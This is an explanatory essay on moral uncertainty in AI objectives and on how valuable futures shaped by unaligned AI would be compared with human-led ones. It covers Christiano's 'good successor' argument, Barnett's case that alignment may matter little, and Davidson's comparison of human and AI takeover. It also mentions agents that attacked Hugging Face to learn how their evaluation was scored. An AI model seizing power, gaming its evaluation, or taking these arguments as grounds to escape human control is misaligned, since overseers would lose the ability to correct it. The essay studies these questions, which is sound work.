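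| Population | Who lives in it | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 billion people at 100 | |
| P2 | 1 billion people at 101 and 99 billion at 1 | No worse, because the first billion gain and the added lives are worth living |
| P3 | 100 billion people at 2 | No worse, because total welfare is the same and everyone is equal |
| P4 | 100 billion people at 3 | Better, because everyone is better off |

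P4 must therefore be better than P1. But many people believe that a world of excellent lives is at least as good as any world of lives barely worth living, however many there are, so P1 must be at least as good as P4. No consistent ranking can satisfy all four judgements. Adding up welfare ranks P4 highest, which contradicts the last judgement, while averaging it ranks P1 highest, which contradicts the step to P2.

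Eckersley therefore argues that AI systems with great power over people's lives should not have an exact objective that ranks every outcome. Learning the objective from human feedback would not avoid the problem, because a learned ranking also has to violate one of the judgements. Some philosophers give up one of the judgements, often by accepting that P4 is better than P1. Eckersley doesn't rule out that some such ranking is correct, but he considers it irresponsible to build one into a powerful system while people disagree so much.

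He would instead keep the uncertainty in the objective, in one of two ways. The first is to leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. At least two of the four comparisons must then stay open, because any three of them settle the fourth. The second is to assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the probabilities of violating each must add up to at least 1, and at least one judgement must have a 25% or greater chance of being violated. For a circle of n judgements, that minimum chance is 1/n.

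An uncertain system still has to act. If it gave equal probability to four rankings, each violating a different judgement, it would be 75% confident of every judgement in the circle. A system that always moved to the population more likely to be better would go from P1 to P2, P3 and P4, then back to P1. One rule Eckersley suggests avoids this by having the system take the action most likely to be best only if its probability of being best exceeds the runner-up's by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Here each population has a 25% chance of being the best, so the system would ask for supervision.

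Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof, and convergent instrumental goals give us reason to doubt it. A system unsure which of a hundred rankings to follow could still be sure that it wanted more energy and computers. Its uncertainty would protect people only if it were also unsure whether taking their resources was acceptable.

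### Two credible views and one choice

People face the same difficulty when they are unsure which moral view is right. Suppose someone finds two views equally credible. View T counts happiness in any kind of mind, while View H counts only human flourishing. They could average the two views' ratings, but the result would depend on the units. The table shows the ratings as given and after rescaling each view so that its lowest rating is 0 and its highest is 1.

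| Future | T | H | Average | T rescaled | H rescaled | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeless universe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flourishing human Earth | 1 | 100 | 50.5 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.5005 |
| Vast happy AI civilisation | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The raw averages favour the AI civilisation by almost ten to one, but after rescaling, the human Earth wins narrowly. The raw result depends on the arbitrary scale of each view's ratings. Multiplying all of View H's ratings by 100 would leave its preferences unchanged, but it would raise the human Earth's average to 5,000.5 and make it win easily.

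Rescaling gives each view the same range, but the result depends on which futures are in the table. If we add a miserable human Earth, rated −1 on View T and −100 on View H, the AI civilisation gets 0.5 on the rescaled View H, because it is halfway between the worst future and the best. Its average rises to 0.75, while the flourishing human Earth stays at about 0.50, so adding a future that nobody would choose reverses the decision.

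Eckersley considers this need for an exchange rate a general obstacle to combining moral theories, and thinks parliaments of theories face a version of it too. Sometimes a better option makes the exchange rate unnecessary. If humans kept a flourishing Earth and the AI civilisation spread elsewhere, the result would score about 1,000 on View T and 100 on View H. That future is at or near the top on both views, so it wins under either method. But such a compromise has to be possible, and it would fail if any universe run mostly by machines scored below zero on View H.

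### Judging how a future comes about

Some of these disputes may matter less if people judge how a future comes about and whether anyone can still correct it, rather than its final state. Arbital gives the analogy of two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's number or a compromise, but both could accept an AI that worked out the mass from experiments.

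People are also poor judges of distant final states. If the ancient Greeks had programmed a superintelligence with their own values, they might have told it to promote glorious deaths in battle, and they might have been horrified by a preview of a future that had outgrown this ideal and cancelled it. Yudkowsky expects that even a very good future would contain something that shocks people today, as the America of 2000 would have shocked most Americans in 1800. But skipping the preview is also dangerous, because the procedure might have a fault that ends the world. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would see the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop it.

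A standard of this kind would be based on whether the people affected had a real say, could discover that something had gone wrong, and could still change it. For example, two civilisations might be equally large and happy, but one has a ruler whom nobody can ever replace and the other governs itself. A standard based on welfare alone would rate them equally, but this one would favour the self-governing civilisation.

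Being able to correct a future is worth something only if corrections tend to be improvements. Suppose people must choose between two constitutions, one worth 100 and the other worth 0, and they are 70% sure which is the good one. If the choice is permanent, its expected value is 70. Now suppose a later generation can switch, and has an 80% chance of replacing a bad constitution but only a 10% chance of abandoning a good one. The expected value rises to

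100 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 87

If the later generation switched at random half the time, it would fall to 50. People who want to keep the future open therefore also have to protect what makes later judgement better than their own, such as free argument and accurate records.

This standard doesn't avoid the earlier questions either. Someone must still decide who has a say, and Yudkowsky admits that handing the decision to humanity is itself a decision. A fair and open process could also lead to something monstrous, so most people would want to rule out some outcomes however they came about. They would even want some changes to be permanent. For example, most people would think a world in which nobody could ever bring back slavery was better than ours, even though it would be harder to change.

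## How valuable a future under unintended objectives would be

People who share a standard of value can still disagree about how good the future would be if AI systems shaped it according to goals nobody intended. Some expect nearly all such futures to be close to worthless. Others expect many to be about as good as a future that humans direct, because the AI systems might have worthwhile lives and humans might waste most of their opportunities. In this debate, an "unaligned" AI is usually one that doesn't try to do what its operators want.

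### The case that almost nothing of value would remain

Yudkowsky has defended the pessimistic view since *Value is Fragile*. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares predict that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would have aims nobody intended and would kill everyone. In 2022, Soares gave a 90% chance that a universe controlled by an unaligned superintelligence would contain little conscious experience, and a 10% chance that it would be good on balance. He expected a superintelligence aligned with humanity's ideal preferences to realise at least 95% of the future's potential value.

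Human extinction alone would not make the future worthless, since the AI might go on to do something wonderful. The pessimistic conclusion needs five premises:

- a highly capable system can have almost any final goal;
- training does not reliably produce the goals that people intend;
- value has many ingredients, and a future that lacks one of them may lose nearly all of it;
- a powerful system makes little of anything that it neither wants nor needs, so the missing ingredients won't appear by accident;
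- nobody else will have enough power to supply them.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook. Pessimists tend to see intelligence as the ability to reach goals, and consciousness, joy and friendship as things humans use that ability to get. On this view, a machine could be intelligent without ever being conscious or happy. But if consciousness is part of how any sophisticated mind works, even a system with a pointless goal would fill the universe with experience. The third premise is also open to doubt, because the formal results on small errors in an objective hold only under conditions that real training may not meet.

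### Sympathy for an AI and approval of its goals

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that unaligned AI systems, flourishing on their own terms, would recover about 25% of the value that people lose by failing to align them. He was very unsure, and said that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%. If every unaligned AI were either as good as an aligned one or worthless, his guess would mean that about one in four was good.

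Christiano separates two questions that people often confuse: whether an AI can suffer or flourish, and so deserves decent treatment, and whether the universe would be good if the AI got what it wanted. Someone can oppose torturing a dictator without wanting him to rule a country. For the long-run future, Christiano thinks the second question matters far more, because an AI's goals would determine what happens to all the other stars and galaxies. He also doubts that good results would come about by luck. Even if the objects an AI wanted to make happened to be conscious, they would probably have very little of the experience people value, because nobody would be trying to produce it.

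Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano suspects that they are comparing AI systems to children. He thinks it would be just as accurate to compare them to corporations and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit, though he considers neither comparison remotely accurate. Companies will be able to train AI systems to seem sympathetic, which might make people who doubt that such a system should inherit the universe look like monsters. He also recognises the opposite danger, since humans are quite capable of mistreating creatures that deserve sympathy.

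### Civilisations that hand control to one another

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a good successor has to be worth more than 0.9.

His first argument that some unaligned AIs would qualify is the golden rule. He would hesitate to let the people of Earth benefit themselves by harming the people of Alpha Centauri, much as he would hesitate to let one country do this to another. If alignment is difficult, our relationship to an unaligned AI may be similar. We have the power because we got here first, but using it to prevent any unaligned AI from existing might seriously risk extinction. A good cosmic citizen might prefer to hand over control.

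The second argument is a thought experiment about an admittedly implausible way to build an AI:

- simulate a planet like Earth, and restart the simulation until evolution produces a civilisation;
- shortly before that civilisation reaches our level of technology, test whether it would do the same for others instead of risking extinction;
- if it would, show its members the real world and give them control.

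If every civilisation did this, each would lose its own world and gain another, and none would have to accept the 10% risk of extinction. The test restricts the exchange to civilisations willing to take part. Without it, selfish civilisations would keep their own worlds and take over others' as well. If only a tenth of civilisations would agree, a civilisation has to run about ten simulations to find a partner.

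To pass the test, the new civilisation must also be one that would test its own successors. Suppose each civilisation in a group has a 60% chance of aligning its own AI, a 5% chance of extinction and a 35% chance of handing over control. If control always passes to another member of the group, the chance of an eventual good outcome is 0.6 ÷ 0.65, or 92%. If half of the handovers go to outsiders who do nothing worthwhile, that chance falls to 73%.

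Christiano thinks the argument should appeal even to people who care only about the direct effects of their choices, because they can't be sure that they are not inside such a simulation, being tested. They would lose a great deal by creating a successor if they are outside a simulation, but being willing to create one would get them out if they are inside.

A commenter objected that the simulated people would run simulations of their own, which the testers would not have enough compute to run in full. The testers would instead have to predict what the simulated people would do afterward, and the commenter thought understanding an alien society that well might be as hard as alignment. Christiano replied that the testers could show the simulated people made-up results, since simulating a person who believes they have seen the result of a large calculation takes much less compute than doing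 the calculation.

The argument makes it plausible that some minds would be acceptable successors even if nobody designed them to serve us. It applies much less to AI systems trained on human text and scored on tasks, because they are not a random draw from the civilisations that evolution might produce. Christiano would still strongly prefer an aligned AI, because humans could then keep thinking before doing anything irreversible. He regards a good successor as a fallback if alignment proves too difficult.

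### Whether good successors are just aligned AIs

One reader suspected that, in Christiano's argument, an unaligned AI is valuable exactly when it is in fact aligned. The reader reasoned that anyone willing to give the universe to a simulated civilisation must hope that it has values somewhat like ours, such as love, curiosity or a dislike of cruelty. Few people would want to give the universe to a civilisation that was boring or motivated purely by hatred.

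Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it is mistaken about what that is. If you prefer oranges but the AI buys apples because it thinks you like them, it is still aligned in his sense. An AI that ignores your wishes and buys oranges because it loves them is not aligned, though you may be pleased with what it buys.

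The objection shows that calling a future good requires a standard, and that a good successor has to meet it. It doesn't show that the successor's values must be close to ours in every detail, or that people must deliberately give it those values. The golden rule also gives a reason to hand over control that depends on how the successor would treat others in our position, not only on how closely its preferences match ours.

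### Barnett's case for a draw

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett goes further than Christiano. He argues that under total utilitarianism, which ranks futures by the sum of everyone's welfare, the value of aligning AI is very uncertain and may be about zero. The usual case for preventing extinction compares a full universe with an empty one, but an AI that replaced humans would probably build its own civilisation, so the comparison is between two civilisations.

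Barnett thinks the AI civilisation could easily be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different brains, it is probably not a rare accident. Several leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and machines could process information in the same way.

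An AI with an odd goal could still have a good life. Barnett sees no great moral difference between a person's desire for a luxury watch and an AI's desire for a paperclip, if satisfying either one feels good. He also doubts that AI goals would be so odd, because AI systems learn human ideas about what matters from human writing. In his estimates, Kokotajlo gave substantial weight to distorted versions of the goals developers specify, which fits Barnett's expectation better than it fits random goals.

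The other half of Barnett's case is that people with aligned AI would become enormously rich and spend the money much as they do now. In 2019, the median American household spent about 3% of its income on gifts and charity, and most of the rest on itself. People also eat meat despite disliking animal suffering, and few want to create as many happy beings as possible. Barnett thinks the choice between conscious and unconscious AI systems for doing work would depend mostly on which were cheaper, as it would in an unaligned future.

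His conclusion applies only to that moral view. He agrees that alignment is clearly valuable if what matters is the survival of the human species or the lives of people alive today.

### Consumption and deliberate altruism

Barnett's critics mostly reply that he overlooks how a small share of resources could produce most of the value, if someone used that share to create excellent lives on purpose. Suppose humans spend 97% of their resources on ordinary consumption, which yields 1 unit of value per unit of resources, and 3% on lives designed to be as good as possible, which yield 1,000. The 3% then produces about 30 times as much value as the rest. The value of the future would then depend mainly on who makes that deliberate effort and whose idea of a good life they use.

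Barnett answers that an AI adds as much welfare by making itself intensely happy as by making somebody else happy. This is correct for each individual, but a selfish being has little reason to create more beings. One critic argues that ten billion people who each perfect their own lives would use a galaxy far less efficiently than a group that wanted to fill it with as many good lives as possible. He adds that current training seems more likely to make AI systems care about outcomes in the world than about their own experiences.

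Another critic uses a simple model to explain why he expects a better future from human values than from an unaligned AI's. In the model, there are a million possible sets of values, and humanity holds a random thousand of them, including the critic's own. An AI aligned with humanity gives his values a weight of 1 in 1,000. An unaligned AI, whose values are drawn at random from the same million, gives them an expected weight of 1 in 1,000,000. The critic needs to think only that some people agree with him, not that most do.

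The thousandfold difference assumes that an AI's values are drawn independently of human values. If an AI also held a thousand sets of values, and training on human text gave each human set a 10% chance of carrying over, the difference would be only tenfold. Barnett also points out that each human generation replaces the last and holds somewhat different values, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. The critic worries about this change too, but less than about unaligned AI, because he shares more background with future humans.

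Another reply to Barnett is that alignment preserves a choice. If AI civilisations turned out to be wonderful, humans who had kept control could still create one. Barnett objects that this is an advantage only if we expect humans to choose well.

### How much of the best possible future humans would reach

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, calls a future near-best if it achieves at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, which is what would happen if things went exceptionally well. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the same series, he and Fin Moorhouse argue that near-best futures are a narrow target. A society could be free, rich and peaceful, yet lose most of the possible value through one serious moral mistake, perhaps about digital minds or how many people should exist. If value is the product of ten factors and a society achieves 80% of the possible score on each, it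 gets only 11% of the maximum value.

A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but engineers build aeroplanes because they are trying to make something that flies. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) therefore examines whether people would find the target and aim at it, and argues that most probably would not.

People with different moral views agree today on goods such as health, partly because health helps with almost everything. Their goals may move far apart as they become more able to pursue what they value for its own sake. Someone who values pleasure might end up wanting undifferentiated bliss, while someone who values satisfied preferences would want a life full of projects.

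If there are objective moral facts, the truth may be so strange that people who learn it don't want to act on it. If there are none, people have little reason to end up with the same values. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, and which physical structures produce them most efficiently, to want the same future.

Wealth might make people more generous once they have satisfied their selfish desires. But Forethought roughly estimates that billionaires give away only about 6% of what their fortunes could earn in a year ($50 billion out of $800 billion). Some selfish desires also have no natural limit, such as wanting more galaxies than a rival.

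Trade is the more promising route, because groups that want different parts of the universe don't have to compete for them. A majority that wanted a pleasant society in the Milky Way, for example, could leave the other galaxies to a small group of utilitarians who wanted to fill them with happy beings. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* suggests there may also be room for compromise between people who want a future with recognisably human values and people who want worthy AI successors quite unlike us.

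Groups gain much less from trade when each wants every galaxy for a different purpose. A group that holds 1% of the resources may then get little more than 1% of what it wants. If a few people hold all the power, the best values may not be represented in the bargaining.

MacAskill now estimates that the expected value of a future in which humanity survives and keeps control is 5% to 10% of the best feasible one, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1%. As an illustration, if the chance of avoiding catastrophe were 80% and a surviving future were worth 10% of the best, removing the remaining risk would add 2% of the best possible value, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72%.

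These figures assume that a future after a takeover by misaligned AI is worth roughly nothing. If all the risk came from takeover and that future were worth a quarter as much as a human-led one, in line with Christiano's guess, removing the risk would add 1.5% instead of 2%. Lowering the estimated value of a human-led future makes alignment matter less in absolute terms, but it doesn't make the two futures equally good. For example, a human-led future worth 10% is still a hundred times as good as an AI-led one worth 0.1%.

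How a future under unaligned AI compares with one under human control depends on who would agree after long reflection. If humans, aliens and AI systems would all reach the same values and act on them, an unaligned AI might reach the narrow range of highly valuable futures on its own. If only beings with similar starting points would agree, human control matters a great deal. If even humans would disagree, both kinds of future probably miss most of the value, and the only advantage of human control is that humans start closer to what we now care about.

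### Futures worse than an empty universe

An AI that was indifferent to suffering could produce a future worse than a universe of paperclips, which would contain nothing good but not necessarily anything bad. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and an AI might build vast numbers of workers that feel something like it if this were the most efficient way to control them. Humans mostly care about one another for evolutionary reasons that wouldn't apply to such a system. One counterargument is that a mind clever enough to foresee the results of its actions doesn't need a signal as crude as pain, though fear or stress might still be useful to it.

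Partial success at alignment could be especially dangerous. An AI whose only goal was to keep humans alive might store them in containers throughout the universe, and one whose only goal was human welfare might ignore suffering in every other kind of mind. Even an AI civilisation that contained nothing good or bad could be worse than none if it took galaxies that aliens would have used well.

Human control does not rule out any of this. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, but in 2025 it killed more than 70 billion land animals. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that aligning AI systems could involve seriously mistreating them if they have moral interests. They imagine Emma, an emulated human brain whose developers confine her, watch her and alter her goals to make her safe. The same steps are standard in existing and foreseeable approaches to alignment,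 and developers could copy the resulting system many times. So while AI consciousness may make an unaligned future better than pessimists expect, it may also make an aligned one worse.

Threats are a further danger whenever groups with different values bargain. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could demand resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat animals on a huge scale. If Bob refuses and she carries out the threat, the world may be worse by his standards than if she had never existed. Even if he gives in, she may spend the resources on things he considers worthless.

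How bad this would be depends on how suffering weighs against happiness. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bads deserve about four to ten times as much weight as comparable goods. With a weight of four, a future becomes worse than nothing once more than 20% of its experience is suffering, assuming the rest is equally intense happiness. With a weight of ten, the threshold is about 9%.

### Takeover by an AI or by a person

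The alternative to an AI takeover might be a takeover by one person or a small group with obedient AI. Davidson (2025) tentatively concludes in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that a human takeover would be worse.

He expects future AI systems, on average, to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Evolution rewarded humans for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, but developers reward AI systems for being honest and kind, and can watch them far more closely than any society watches its members.

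But whoever takes over the world won't be a random person or AI, and Davidson recognizes that this selection could reverse the comparison. To illustrate, suppose we score the values of AI systems and humans, and both sets of scores follow bell curves. AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 30, humans average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and only those scoring below 30 would seize power. The AI systems that seize power then average about 14, and the humans about 26. Because AI systems' values vary more, those that seize power have worse values than the humans who do, even though AI systems have better values on average.

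Davidson thinks this picture is too simple. Whether someone seizes power depends more on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom than on how good their long-term aims are. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, but they might still have given it fairly good aims. People who seize power tend to be self-obsessed and callous, and may be sadistic or vengeful, which he considers less likely in an AI. They are also more likely than an AI to mishandle threats, unless they take advice from their own AI.

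Davidson's main doubt is that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward steady progress and efficient use of resources, with only a little training in kindness. He thinks such systems might waste large parts of the future, though he would still expect them to create a lot of value. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to learn how their evaluation was scored, fit this concern better than they fit his description of early 2025 models as humble and cooperative.

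A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had earlier concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation. Both sides are comparing guesses about the worst humans with guesses about the worst AIs, which don't exist yet. The post's argument also doesn't count against broadly shared human control. Dictatorship is a particularly bad form of human control, because a sole ruler has nobody to trade with and the best values have little chance of influence.

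### How the verdict depends on the premises

The table shows how an unaligned future compares with a human-led one for someone who mainly values good lives. "Values converge" means AI systems would come to value what this person would value after reflection, and would act on it. "Trade works" means groups with different values could make bargains and prevent threats, and someone who shared this person's values would still have something to offer. A high human baseline means a human-led future would achieve most of the possible value.

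| Values converge | AIs are conscious | Trade works | Human baseline | Verdict on the unaligned future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | High | Little is lost |
| Yes | Either | Either | Low | It could be better than the human-led future |
| No | No | No | High | Nearly everything is lost, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect |
| No | No | No | Low | It is nearly worthless, but improving human-led futures could add more value than preventing it |
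| No | Yes | No | High | Much is lost, and whether the rest is good or bad depends on what the AIs' lives are like |
| No | Yes | No | Low | The two may be close, as Barnett argues, unless even a little human altruism would produce most of the value |
| No | Either | Yes | High | Much is lost, but bargaining saves part of it |
| No | Either | Yes | Low | The future whose bargaining gives good values more influence is better, which is probably the human-led one if power is widely shared |
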